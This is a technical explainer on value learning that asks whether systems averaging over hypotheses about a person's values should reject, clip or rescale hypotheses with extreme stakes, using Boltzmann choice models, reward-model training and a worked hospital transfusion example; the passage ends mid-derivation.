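# Should models of human values reject hypotheses that attribute extreme stakes?

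## Value hypotheses, stakes and the three treatments

Value learning is a field of artificial intelligence research that aims to build systems that work out what people want from evidence such as their actions, choices and answers to questions. The evidence rarely settles what they want, so a cautious design keeps several candidate accounts of a person's values and gives each a probability. *Value learning*, a wiki article on the online forum LessWrong, credits the idea to Daniel Dewey, who proposed in 2011 that designers give an agent many possible utility functions instead of one and have it maximise the expected value across them.

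Some of those accounts may attach enormous importance to a single outcome. Expected value multiplies importance by probability, so an account that is very probably false can still determine what the system does. Designers can respond by giving such accounts zero probability, by capping the values in them, or by shrinking those values to the scale of the values in other accounts. Moral philosophers face a similar problem when they are unsure which ethical theory is right. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, examines the rule of maximising expected moral value across theories, which very improbable theories can dominate. The replies Baker discusses include bounded value functions and normalisation, which correspond to capping and shrinking.

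### Why a large utility needs a unit

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that the person prefers. If the only evidence is a ranking, any numbers in the right order will do. Preferences between gambles also constrain the relative sizes of the gaps between the numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, Bangkok must be 3/4. If Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, Bangkok must be 4. Each number on the second scale is four times the number on the first, plus one, and both scales represent the same preferences.

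John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the general result in the 1940s. If a person's preferences between lotteries meet a few consistency conditions, the person acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility function $u$. Any function $u' = au + b$, with $a$ positive, describes the same preferences equally well. In this change, called a positive affine transformation, $b$ moves the zero and $a$ changes the unit. It preserves the ratios between differences, so the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff on both scales.

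A utility of a million means nothing by itself, because multiplying all of a person's utilities by a million changes none of their choices. But the scale matters a great deal when a system averages over two utility functions. Scott Garrabrant gave an example in reply to Chris_Leong's LessWrong post *Is there a difference between uncertainty over your utility function and uncertainty over outcomes?* (2019). Suppose a human life and a chicken's life are equally valuable on one hypothesis, the human life is a million times more valuable on another, and each hypothesis has probability one half. If the value of a human life is set to 1 on both hypotheses, a human is worth about two chickens on average. If the value of a chicken's life is set to 1 instead, the same preferences and probabilities make a human worth about 500,000 chickens.

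In *Loudness*, a technical note from a Machine Intelligence Research Institute workshop, Fallenstein and Stiennon (2014) doubt that a system learning somebody else's utilities can compare two hypotheses by the strength of the feelings each involves. The system uses utility functions only because they describe the other agent's behaviour, and nothing in that description makes the preferences on one hypothesis "twice as strong" as those on another. To compare the two, the designer has to add an assumption.

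The later sections reuse the following example. Ana is unconscious in hospital and has lost blood. She has refused transfusions in the past, as some people do on religious grounds, and her doctors can't ask her now. They can transfuse her or treat her without blood, and the system advising them has two hypotheses about her values. On the ordinary hypothesis, Ana's refusals were lapses from what she wanted overall, and transfusing is better for her by 10 units. On the extreme hypothesis, bloodless treatment is better for her by 1,000,000 units. One unit is the value to Ana of leaving hospital a day earlier, which is assumed to be the same on both hypotheses. The transfusion is therefore worth ten such days to her on the ordinary hypothesis, and avoiding it is worth a million, or more than 2,700 years, on the extreme one.

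The stakes of a hypothesis are the difference in utility it assigns between the available options, relative to a reference outcome. A hypothesis has extreme stakes if its stakes are many times larger than those of its rivals. If transfusing is the reference outcome, with a utility of zero, bloodless treatment has a utility of −10 on the ordinary hypothesis and +1,000,000 on the extreme one.

### From behaviour to probabilities

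A system that learns from Ana's past choices needs a rule for turning them into probabilities. Bayes' theorem supplies it. Each hypothesis $h$ starts with a prior, its probability before the system sees any behaviour. The likelihood is the probability that Ana would have acted as she did if $h$ were true. Multiplying the two, and dividing by a constant so that the results add up to 1, gives the posterior, which is the probability of $h$ in the light of the evidence:

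$$P(h \mid \text{behaviour}) \propto P(\text{behaviour} \mid h)\,P(h)$$

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied this rule to inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the task of inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. A reward function is a step-by-step utility function. It gives each situation a number, and the agent tries to collect a large total. Earlier methods looked for one reward function that explained the behaviour, but Ramachandran and Amir objected that behaviour usually contains too little information to identify one. In their small example, an agent's route makes sense if it values any one of three places. They therefore computed a probability distribution over reward functions, starting from priors, several of which cap the size of any reward.

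The likelihood depends on how people choose, and people do not always choose what is best for them. The usual model is the Boltzmann choice rule, in which the probability of an option $c$ is proportional to the exponential of its value times a reliability parameter $\alpha$:

$$P(c) = \frac{e^{\alpha U(c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\alpha U(c')}}$$

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that the person picks at random when $\alpha = 0$ and, in the limit as $\alpha$ grows, always picks the best option. With only two options, the formula for the chance of picking one of them reduces to $1/(1+e^{-\alpha D})$, where $D$ is that option's advantage over the other. If $\alpha = 0.1$, an advantage of 10 gives a 73 per cent chance of picking the better option, an advantage of 20 gives 88 per cent, and an advantage of 100 gives more than 99.99 per cent.

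Suppose that $\alpha$ is 0.1 on both hypotheses and that each of Ana's past decisions had the same stakes as today's. On the ordinary hypothesis she would refuse a transfusion by mistake 27 per cent of the time, while on the extreme hypothesis she would refuse practically every time. Each refusal therefore multiplies the odds of the extreme hypothesis by about 3.7. If that hypothesis starts with a probability of 0.001, four independent refusals raise its probability to 0.16, and six raise it to 0.73.

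A value hypothesis has two parts: a set of utilities and a value of $\alpha$. The formula contains only their product, so doubling every utility and halving $\alpha$ leaves the predictions unchanged. Most current Bayesian IRL methods require the designer to specify $\alpha$ beforehand, according to *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) reports that the standard approach to learning from human feedback also fixes $\alpha$, treating it as a measure of how noisy the feedback is.

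Fixing $\alpha$ makes it possible to infer from a person's mistakes how much more they value one option than another. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what unlimited data of different kinds can reveal about a reward function. Perfectly consistent comparisons reveal essentially the order of the options. Comparisons with Boltzmann noise of a known $\alpha$ also reveal the distances between them, because a person who picks the worse option 27 per cent of the time must see a smaller gap than one who picks it 1 per cent of the time. Skalse and colleagues warn that this result depends very heavily on the exact form of the noise.

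Researchers disagree about how far to trust that form. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) derives the Boltzmann rule from axioms, the central one being that the relative preference between two actions should not depend on what else is available. But Pitis offers the axioms as a standard for how an artificial agent should choose, not as a description of people. The derivation also needs at least three options. With two, any rule that favours the better option more strongly as the gap widens satisfies the central axiom, so the derivation gives no special support for using the Boltzmann rule to model Ana's yes-or-no decisions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise the more serious objection that human errors are systematic. People respond to the framing of a question, weigh losses more heavily than gains and misjudge very small and very large probabilities. Random noise around the best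 choice captures none of these patterns.

Reward models rest on the same rule. A reward model is a network that developers train on human comparisons to score the outputs of an AI system, and the scores then steer the system's further training. The standard version uses a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it out, each item has a hidden positive strength, and the chance that a judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$ is the strength of $i$ divided by the sum of the two strengths. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the item's score, gives

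$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}$$

This is the Boltzmann rule for two options with $\alpha$ set to 1. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that options with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen, and that a wide gap brings the probability of choosing the higher-scoring option close to 1. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), which trained reward models on people's choices between short video clips, adjusts the formula because human raters have a constant chance of error, even when the gap is extreme.

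The zero of the scores is arbitrary, since adding the same constant to every score changes no probability. Developers treat the unit as arbitrary too. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) rescales the scores every 100,000 steps to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05, a value chosen by trial and error because training is very sensitive to the size of the rewards. With a single reward function, changing the unit in this way does not change the ranking of the options.

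### Averaging over the hypotheses

Once each hypothesis has a probability $p_h$ and a utility function $u_h$, the standard way to decide is to choose the option $o$ with the highest average:

$$V(o) = \sum_h p_h\,u_h(o)$$

Ramachandran and Amir proved that planning with the average reward function is the right choice if the aim is to lose as little value as possible on average. Their proof uses the fact that the value of any fixed course of action is a weighted sum of the rewards along the way. The average of its values over many reward functions therefore equals its value under the average reward function, so a system can average the reward functions first and then plan once.

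One very large number can dominate an average. Fallenstein and Stiennon make this exact by splitting every utility function into a shape, which runs from 0 at the worst outcome to 1 at the best, and a scale, which is the distance between worst and best in the original units. Probability and scale affect the decision only through their product. Fallenstein and Stiennon adjust these products to sum to 1 and call each result the loudness of its hypothesis. If the extreme hypothesis about Ana has a probability of 0.001, its product is 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000, while the ordinary hypothesis has a product of 0.999 × 10 = 9.99. The extreme hypothesis therefore has 99 per cent of the loudness.

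### Rejecting, clipping and rescaling

The treatments intervene at different places in that sum.

Rejecting a hypothesis changes its probability but not its utilities. The designer sets a limit on stakes, gives every hypothesis beyond it a probability of zero (or a negligible one), and scales up the remaining probabilities so that the total is 1.

Clipping changes a hypothesis's values but keeps its probability. The designer picks a cap $C$ and measures each outcome's value relative to the reference outcome. Any value above $C$ becomes $C$, and any value below $-C$ becomes $-C$. A saturating transform, such as a sigmoid curve, is a version of clipping that flattens large values gradually and keeps their order.

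Rescaling changes a hypothesis's unit of utility. The designer multiplies all the hypothesis's utilities by one positive constant, chosen so that their spread matches that of its rivals. The probability stays the same, and the preferences do too because this is a positive affine transformation. There are several ways to measure spread. The simplest, which Stuart Armstrong describes in *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, sets the difference in utility between the best and worst available options to 1 for every hypothesis.

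With only two options, clipping and rescaling look alike because both shrink the gap between them, but a third option shows the difference. Suppose that the doctors could also give Ana a product made from one component of blood, and that on the extreme hypothesis this is worth 900,000 more than a full transfusion. Rescaling to a range of 1 gives the full transfusion, the blood product and bloodless treatment values of 0, 0.9 and 1, so the blood product is still worse than bloodless treatment by a tenth of the range. Clipping at 100 gives them values of 0, 100 and 100. The extreme hypothesis then no longer favours bloodless treatment over the blood product, and the ordinary hypothesis alone decides between them.

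The table gives the expected advantage of bloodless treatment over transfusion when these are the only two options, for three probabilities of the extreme hypothesis. The system recommends bloodless treatment when the advantage is positive.

| Treatment | Probability 0.001 | Probability 0.2 | Probability 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain averaging) | 0.001 × 1,000,000 − 0.999 × 10 = 990.01: bloodless | 0.2 × 1,000,000 − 0.8 × 10 = 199,992: bloodless | 0.6 × 1,000,000 − 0.4 × 10 = 599,996: bloodless |
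| Rejecting | 0 × 1,000,000 − 1 × 10 = −10: transfuse | −10: transfuse | −10: transfuse |
| Clipping at 100 | 0.001 × 100 − 0.999 × 10 = −9.89: transfuse | 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 10 = 12: bloodless | 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 10 = 56: bloodless |
| Rescaling both ranges to 1 | 0.001 × 1 − 0.999 × 1 = −0.998: transfuse | 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.6: transfuse | 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2: bloodless |

In three of the four rows, the recommendation switches to bloodless treatment once the extreme hypothesis is probable enough. The threshold is about 1 in 100,000 under plain averaging, 1 in 11 under clipping, and 1 in 2 under rescaling, where the decision goes to whichever hypothesis is more probable. Under rejecting, the recommendation never switches, because the extreme hypothesis starts with a prior of zero. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so the probability stays at zero however many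 times Ana refused blood. A hypothesis with a negligible but positive prior could in principle become probable after enough refusals.

Rescaling is closer to rejecting than it looks, at least in its effect on the decision. Because only the product of probability and scale counts, rescaling has the same effect here as leaving the utilities alone and dividing the odds of the extreme hypothesis by 100,000. The two treatments differ in what the system believes. If Ana's doctors ask how likely it is that she objects to blood above everything else, a system that rescales can still report 0.6, while a system that rejects the hypothesis will report zero.

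The table also depends on using days as the unit. In hours, the stakes are 240 on the ordinary hypothesis and 24,000,000 on the extreme one, so a cap left at 100 reduces both to 100. At a probability of 0.2, the sum is then 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 100 = −60, and the recommendation under clipping changes from bloodless treatment to transfusing. To keep the original recommendation, the designer has to convert the cap to 2,400. A limit for rejecting needs the same conversion, but rescaling gives identical results in days and hours.

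## How learning from behaviour produces extreme-stakes hypotheses

The example of Ana started from the extreme hypothesis. A system that learns from behaviour can also arrive at such hypotheses on its own, because ordinary choices constrain the size of a utility function much less than its shape.

### Large stakes with low reliability

The Boltzmann rule always multiplies utilities by $\alpha$, so behaviour depends only on the product of the two. Suppose that Ana refused blood in 73 of 100 past decisions. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, the best explanation is that avoiding blood is worth 10 days to her. If $\alpha$ is 0.000001, the best explanation is that avoiding blood is worth 1,000,000 days to her, but she is so unreliable that she still accepts it 27 per cent of the time. Both hypotheses give every possible record of refusals the same probability, so more decisions of the same kind can never show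 which is right.

Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, describe this ambiguity for two-player games, in which a careful player with low stakes behaves exactly like an erratic player with high stakes. To get a unique answer, they assume they know the overall size of the reward weights (strictly, the length of the weight vector). The size of the estimated rewards then depends on this assumption, so assuming a size ten times too large makes the estimates ten times too large. In a simulation with a true size of 5, they tried assumed sizes from a tenth of the true value to ten times that value. Under every assumption, the data still gave accurate estimates of the features' relative importance.

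Researchers use several conventions to set the scale of a utility function. *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (2026) fixes the noise and estimates only the utility weights. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) sets the worst outcome to 0 and the best to 1, and estimates $\alpha$ on that scale. The choice of convention does little harm within a single utility function. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a system with the wrong $\alpha$ still learns a reward function that ranks all courses of action correctly, provided that the person follows the Boltzmann rule and the environment stays the same. They also prove that no other error in the Boltzmann model is guaranteed to preserve the ranking. But a correct ranking within each hypothesis isn't enough for a system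 that averages over hypotheses.

A fixed unit removes the ambiguity if the same $\alpha$ applies to all of Ana's choices. Suppose that, offered two discharge dates ten days apart, she picks the earlier one 73 per cent of the time. Since the unit is a day, $\alpha$ must be 0.1, which rules out the million-day explanation of her refusals. That explanation would require her to be 100,000 times less reliable about blood than about discharge dates. Nobody would believe that, but a frightened patient could well be five or ten times less reliable in one kind of decision than in another, and assuming a single $\alpha$ would then make the estimated stakes wrong by the same factor.

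*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) studies a related problem in reward models, where raters give some comparisons more attention than others. Without further restrictions, differences in reward, attention and default habits can all explain the same comparisons. Bradley-Terry scores perfectly fit a habit of favouring familiar formats or short answers, even if the raters would not endorse that habit on reflection. The fitted scores then represent a strong habit as a strong value.

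Evidence other than choices helps only in part. *Time will tell* (2018), an economics paper on noisy choice, proposes response times as a second source of information, because choices reveal nothing about preferences without assumptions about the noise. People tend to decide faster when the gap between the options is wide. Under the usual assumptions about noise, response times can be used to calculate choice probabilities for pairs of options that nobody has yet faced. Those probabilities still depend on the product of $\alpha$ and the gap, so they don't provide a unit for measuring the gap itself.

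### Choices that never vary

Now suppose that the system knows $\alpha$, which is 1, and that Ana has refused blood ten times out of ten. Let $D$ be the value to her, in days, of avoiding blood. The probability of ten refusals is

$$\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-D}}\right)^{10}$$

The probability of ten refusals keeps rising with the gap $D$, so no finite gap fits best. It is 99.95 per cent at a gap of 10, and larger gaps raise it only very slightly.

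The same problem arises when statisticians rate players in sport. *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* (2026) gives the example of a player who has won all five games against an opponent. The best-fitting probability of winning is 1, which requires an infinite difference in ability. Lester Ford showed in 1957 that the estimates are finite exactly when, however one divides the players into two groups, somebody in each group has beaten somebody in the other. If the data fail this condition, the statistician can penalise large differences or add imaginary games. Adding one imaginary tie to Ana's record, counted as half a refusal and half an acceptance, reduces the best-fitting gap from infinity to $\ln(10.5/0.5)$, or about 3.

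Reward models have the same fault because they use the same formula. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) worked out the consequences for language models in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. Developers usually train a language model to score highly on the reward model, with a penalty for differing from the original language model. If raters always prefer one answer to another, the fitted gap in reward is infinite, and the optimal language model never gives the losing answer, however heavy the penalty.

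The best-fitting gap can be infinite even when people in general disagree about which answer is better. If 80 per cent of people prefer one answer, the correct gap is $\ln 4$, about 1.4. But three raters drawn at random will all prefer that answer about half the time, and the best-fitting gap is then infinite. Large datasets for language models contain many pairs with only a few ratings each.

In practice, reward models give finite scores because developers regularise them, which stops them from fitting the data exactly. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues consider this underfitting crucial, and argue that its protection is lost in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2024) implies that reward models are not safe either, since their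 standard training target is also a preference probability of 1.

The proposed remedies all make the gap finite, by different means:

- Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues change what the training maximises. The standard objective uses the log-odds of a preference, so raising a probability from 98 to 99 per cent counts as much as raising it from 50 to 67. Their method, identity preference optimisation (IPO), uses the probability itself, and the two steps then count as 1 point and 17. According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), IPO's squared loss also keeps the trained model's relative probabilities for two answers from moving too far from those of the starting model.
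- Kim and colleagues replace the target of 1 with a probability that depends on how far apart the raters scored the two answers. The best-fitting gap is then the difference in ratings times a constant, which they tune on held-out data.
- Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, put a prior on the preference probability. With their uniform prior, the best-fitting gap is $\ln(1+N/\lambda)$, where $N$ is the number of example comparisons that the reward model receives and $\lambda$ is the weight of the prior. With $\lambda = 1$, the gap is 0.7 for one example and 2.8 for sixteen.

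On MT-bench, a test of conversation scored from 1 to 10, Kim and colleagues' method reached 7.53 with a seven-billion-parameter model, against 7.40 for DPO and 6.50 for IPO. With human votes in place of AI ratings, their method scored 7.23 and DPO 6.49. But these scores measure the quality of the answers, and a model can give good answers without having learned the right distances between them. Those distances depend on a constant the designer chose, whether the strength of the penalty, the multiplier on the ratings or the weight of the prior.

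### How the scale of the prior reaches the decision

A Bayesian system does not need a best-fitting gap, since its prior makes very large gaps improbable from the start. Suppose that the prior on $D$ is a normal distribution centred on 0 with standard deviation $s$. After ten refusals the posterior is

$$P(D \mid \text{ten refusals}) \propto \frac{e^{-D^2/2s^2}}{(1+e^{-D})^{10}}$$

The most probable gap $D$ solves $10/(1+e^{D}) = D/s^2$, where the pull of the data (left) balances the pull of the prior (right). The table compares this gap with the posterior mean, the average of all possible gaps weighted by their probabilities. The last column adds an eleventh decision, in which Ana accepts blood.

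| Standard deviation of the prior | Most probable gap, ten refusals | Mean gap, ten refusals | Mean gap, ten refusals and one acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.2 | 9.8 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 9.3 | 82 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 13.5 | 800 | 2.8 |

As the prior widens, the most probable gap grows slowly, but the mean gap grows almost in proportion to the prior's standard deviation. Ten refusals are about equally likely under any gap $D$ above 5 or so, so they rule out negative gaps but leave the positive half of the prior nearly unchanged. The mean of that half is about 0.8 times the standard deviation. More refusals hardly help. With a standard deviation of 100, a hundred refusals in a row give a mean of 83.

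A single acceptance is evidence against an enormous gap, because a person with such a gap would almost never accept. How strong that evidence is depends on the model of error. If the system allows for a constant chance of error, as *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* does, and assumes that Ana answers at random one time in ten, it can dismiss her acceptance as a slip. Large gaps then become plausible again, and with a standard deviation of 100 the mean gap goes back up to about 80.

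Whether extreme-stakes hypotheses matter depends on which summary of the posterior the system acts on. Ramachandran and Amir's theorem on planning with the average reward function implies that the system should act on the mean, the summary that depends most on the scale of the prior.

Suppose Ana's doctors now expect bloodless treatment to keep her in hospital 50 days longer than a transfusion would. With a prior standard deviation of 10, avoiding blood is worth 9.8 days on average, and the system recommends the transfusion. With a standard deviation of 100, it is worth 82 days on average, and the system recommends bloodless treatment. Ana's ten refusals are the same in both cases. A system that acted on the most probable gap would recommend the transfusion both times, but it would ignore the chance that the gap is much larger. On the wider prior, the probability that avoiding blood is worth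 more than 50 days is 63 per cent.

Ramachandran and Amir treat the overall scale of rewards as unimportant. Their proof that one can sample the posterior efficiently requires a cap on rewards that shrinks as the number of situations grows. They reply that one can multiply the rewards by a constant after computing the mean without changing which course of action is best. This is true for planning, but in learning, a tighter cap with the same $\alpha$ makes every choice look closer to random, so the system interprets the same behaviour differently. Raising $\alpha$ to compensate would undo the gain in efficiency, because their bound depends on the product of $\alpha$ and the cap.

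### Values and errors in planning

So far the system has relied on the assumption that people pick the better option more often than the worse one. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what it could learn without that assumption. They describe a person as a pair consisting of a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes the person's biases. Even complete data on what the person would do in every situation would not identify the reward function, because any reward function can be paired with a planner that ignores it and produces the same behaviour. So a hypothesis that puts Ana's stakes at a million days is compatible with anything she does.

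Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour won't reliably find the right one. Mindermann and Armstrong measure the complexity of a pair (a set of values and a way of acting on them) by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it, and find three useless pairs that are about as simple as any that fit the behaviour. In the first, the person values nothing and just behaves as observed. In the second, the person values each observed action for its own sake and always takes the largest immediate reward. In the third, the person dislikes every observed action and always takes the option with the smallest reward. Every pair that fits the behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it, and a few lines of code turn a description of the behaviour into any of these three.

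The same reversal works on the true pair of planner and reward function. If we change the sign of every reward and have the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward function it receives, the behaviour stays the same and the program is hardly longer. In the Boltzmann rule, this means putting a minus sign in front of both $\alpha$ and the utilities.

Mindermann and Armstrong's problem arises even though they restrict all rewards to the range from −1 to 1, so capping stakes does not solve it. A system could put a sensible limit on how much Ana cares about blood and still be wrong about whether she wants it. A preference for simple hypotheses also does little to rule out extreme stakes, since a program that prints $10^{100}$ is scarcely longer than one that prints 10.

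Their claim that the sensible pair is more complex than the useless ones is less secure, and they offer it as a conjecture. Their reason is that the sensible pair has to specify the exact strength of every bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. But the shortest description of what people do may be one that uses their actual values and ways of thinking, in which case the sensible pair would be about as simple as its rivals. The reversed pair would then be tied with it, and the system would need some other basis for choosing.

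Mindermann and Armstrong call such grounds normative assumptions. These are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and observation alone can't supply them. The Boltzmann rule with a positive $\alpha$ is one such assumption, and a limit on stakes would be another. It would be unfair to ask defenders of a limit to derive it from behaviour, since the rest of the model isn't derived that way either.

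Weaker assumptions may sometimes be enough. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider people who choose badly at first and improve with experience. They assume either that a person's accumulated regret stays low or that the person's behaviour approaches the Boltzmann rule. They prove guarantees for some inference methods and impossibility results for others.

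### From small outcomes to large ones

Most choices that a system can observe concern small outcomes, and it may have to apply what it learned from them to very large ones. Suppose that it watches people decide whether to prevent up to ten days of illness, and then has to compare public-health programmes that would prevent a million. One candidate utility function is linear, $u(x) = x$. Another levels off at 1,000:

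$$u(x) = 1000\left(1-e^{-x/1000}\right)$$

For ten days of illness, the first function gives 10 and the second gives 9.95. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, people would choose to prevent the ten days 73.1 per cent of the time under the first function and 73.0 per cent under the second. It would take about 200,000 such choices for the difference to equal one standard error. But for a million days, the first function gives 1,000,000 and the second gives 1,000.

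The designer's choice of functional form therefore determines how readily the system assigns extreme values to unfamiliar situations, before anyone has made a relevant choice. In *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Chan and van der Schaar (2021) say that the original Bayesian IRL methods make reward a linear combination of features of the situation, which they call a very restrictive class. A linear model readily produces extreme values because it treats a thousand times as much of a feature as worth a thousand times as much, even far beyond anything the system has observed. Chan and van der Schaar allow more flexible functions and give the reward in each situation a prior mean of 0 and a variance of 1. This makes extreme values very unlikely, since a reward above 3 or below −3 has a prior probability of about 0.3 per cent.

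Extreme values can also occur in a reward function that fits behaviour in familiar situations perfectly. Skalse and Abate show that even unlimited data from a Boltzmann chooser with a known $\alpha$ leave the reward function only partially identifiable, so several different reward functions fit equally well. These functions can assign different rewards to chance outcomes as long as the expected value is the same. Suppose that a treatment causes a rare complication in 1 patient in 1,000. On one hypothesis, the complication and an ordinary recovery are both worth 0 to the patient. On another, the complication is worth −1,000,000 and an ordinary recovery +1,001. The treatment's expected value differs by only a fraction of a unit between the two hypotheses, so both predict practically the same choices. If the system then advises a hospital where the complication affects 1 patient in 100, the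 treatment's expected value is unchanged on the first hypothesis but about 9,000 units lower on the second.

The other source of freedom is timing. One can add a large amount to the reward for entering a situation and subtract it again on leaving, after adjusting for the discount factor, the number below 1 by which a reward loses value for each step of delay. In symbols, the reward for moving from situation $s$ to situation $s'$ becomes

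$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $a$ is the action, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\Phi$ can be any bounded function of the situation. The additions cancel along every path, apart from a constant that depends only on the starting point. If $\Phi$ is 1,000,000 in some situation, the reward function contains enormous numbers that make no difference to the stakes. A designer who screened hypotheses for large rewards would reject it for no good reason.

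However, the cancellation can fail if the discount factor changes. If the system learns this reward function with a discount factor of 0.99 and uses it with one of 0.98, it gets a spurious bonus of 10,000 for entering that situation on the next step. Skalse and Abate prove that any change of discount factor, however small, can produce the largest error that their measure of distance between reward functions allows, except in environments where actions have no influence on what happens next. The same holds for any change in the probabilities of outcomes.

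Work from the past two years has mostly looked for ways to work despite this ambiguity. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains part of it by noting that $S$ situations and $A$ actions give $S \times A$ unknown rewards but only $S \times (A-1)$ independent choice probabilities, so the analyst has to fix one reward in each situation by assumption. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes two conventions for doing this, one from econometrics and one from machine learning, and stresses that a better estimator could not remove the ambiguity, because it comes from the model.

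Observing people in more varied circumstances reduces the ambiguity. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that an experimenter who can set the probabilities of outcomes needs only a small number of environments to recover a perfectly consistent agent's reward function, except for its zero and unit. In the hospital example, observing choices at different complication rates would distinguish the two hypotheses. Amin and Singh regard the choice of zero and unit as trivial, like the choice between dollars and cents, and set the lowest reward to 0 and the highest to 1. This is reasonable for a single agent, but doing it to each of several rival hypotheses is called rescaling, and it changes what the system does.

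When no more data are available, *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes keeping every reward function that fits the data and choosing the action whose worst possible loss is smallest. The designer can also use the size of that loss to judge whether the data are good enough for the task. The method assigns no probabilities to the reward functions, and it assumes that every reward lies between 0 and 1. It needs this limit because, if the only evidence is a person's ranking of two options, multiplying all the rewards by a million fits that evidence just as well, and the worst possible loss could be infinite. A worst-case rule is even more exposed to extreme stakes than averaging is, because a hypothesis can determine the choice however improbable it is.

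## How an unlikely hypothesis takes over the decision

Unlike a worst-case rule, averaging weights each hypothesis by its probability. But stakes need not have an upper limit, so a hypothesis with any probability above zero can dominate the average if its stakes are large enough.

### Why power is probability times stakes

Suppose that a system is choosing between options $A$ and $B$. Write $D_h$ for how much better $A$ is than $B$ if hypothesis $h$ is true. Subtracting one option's average from the other's gives

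$$V(A)-V(B)=\sum_h p_h\,u_h(A)-\sum_h p_h\,u_h(B)=\sum_h p_h D_h$$

Each hypothesis adds one term to this sum, and the system picks $A$ if the total is positive. The size of the term, $p_h|D_h|$, is the hypothesis's power over the decision. If one hypothesis has more power than all the others combined, it determines the choice by itself.

Extreme hypotheses on opposite sides don't reliably cancel out. Suppose avoiding blood has a 0.0010 probability of being worth 1,000,000 days to Ana, and receiving it has a 0.0009 probability of being worth the same. Together, these hypotheses still favour bloodless treatment by 100 days, ten times what the ordinary hypothesis contributes on the other side.

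Some sensitivity to stakes is desirable. Makins, in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, compares it to wearing a seat belt, which makes sense even though a crash is unlikely. He also describes a lottery winner who is unsure which of two moral theories is right. On the first, giving the money to a malaria charity has a value of 1,000 and giving it to family has a value of 10. On the second, the values are 40 for the charity and 60 for family. If the first theory has a probability of 0.4 and the second 0.6, the expected value is 424 for the charity and 40 for family. The charity's expected value would still be slightly higher if the first theory had a probability of only 2 per cent. Makins calls it "swamping" when an implausible theory dominates a choice, and regards it as the downside of the same sensitivity to stakes.

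Evidence can quickly weaken an extreme-stakes hypothesis if the hypotheses make different predictions. Suppose again that $\alpha$ is 0.1 and that Ana answers at random one time in ten. She would then accept blood about 71 per cent of the time on the ordinary hypothesis and 5 per cent of the time on the extreme one, so each acceptance divides the odds of the extreme hypothesis by 14. If the extreme hypothesis starts with a probability of 0.001, it has about 100 times the power of the ordinary one, and two acceptances would be enough to reverse the recommendation.

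The danger comes from hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well. If someone refuses an option every time, for example, any very large gap in value between the options would explain the refusals, so only the prior can limit how much these hypotheses affect the decision.

### How fast the prior has to fall

Let $s$ be the size of the stakes, starting at 1, and suppose that its prior density falls as $s^{-k}$. This is a power law, the standard example of a heavy tail. For the probabilities to add up to 1, $k$ must be greater than 1 and the density must be $(k-1)s^{-k}$. Multiplying by $s$ and summing over all stakes up to a limit $M$ gives their contribution to the expected stakes (for any $k$ other than 2):

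$$\int_1^M s\,(k-1)s^{-k}\,ds=\frac{k-1}{k-2}\left(1-M^{2-k}\right)$$

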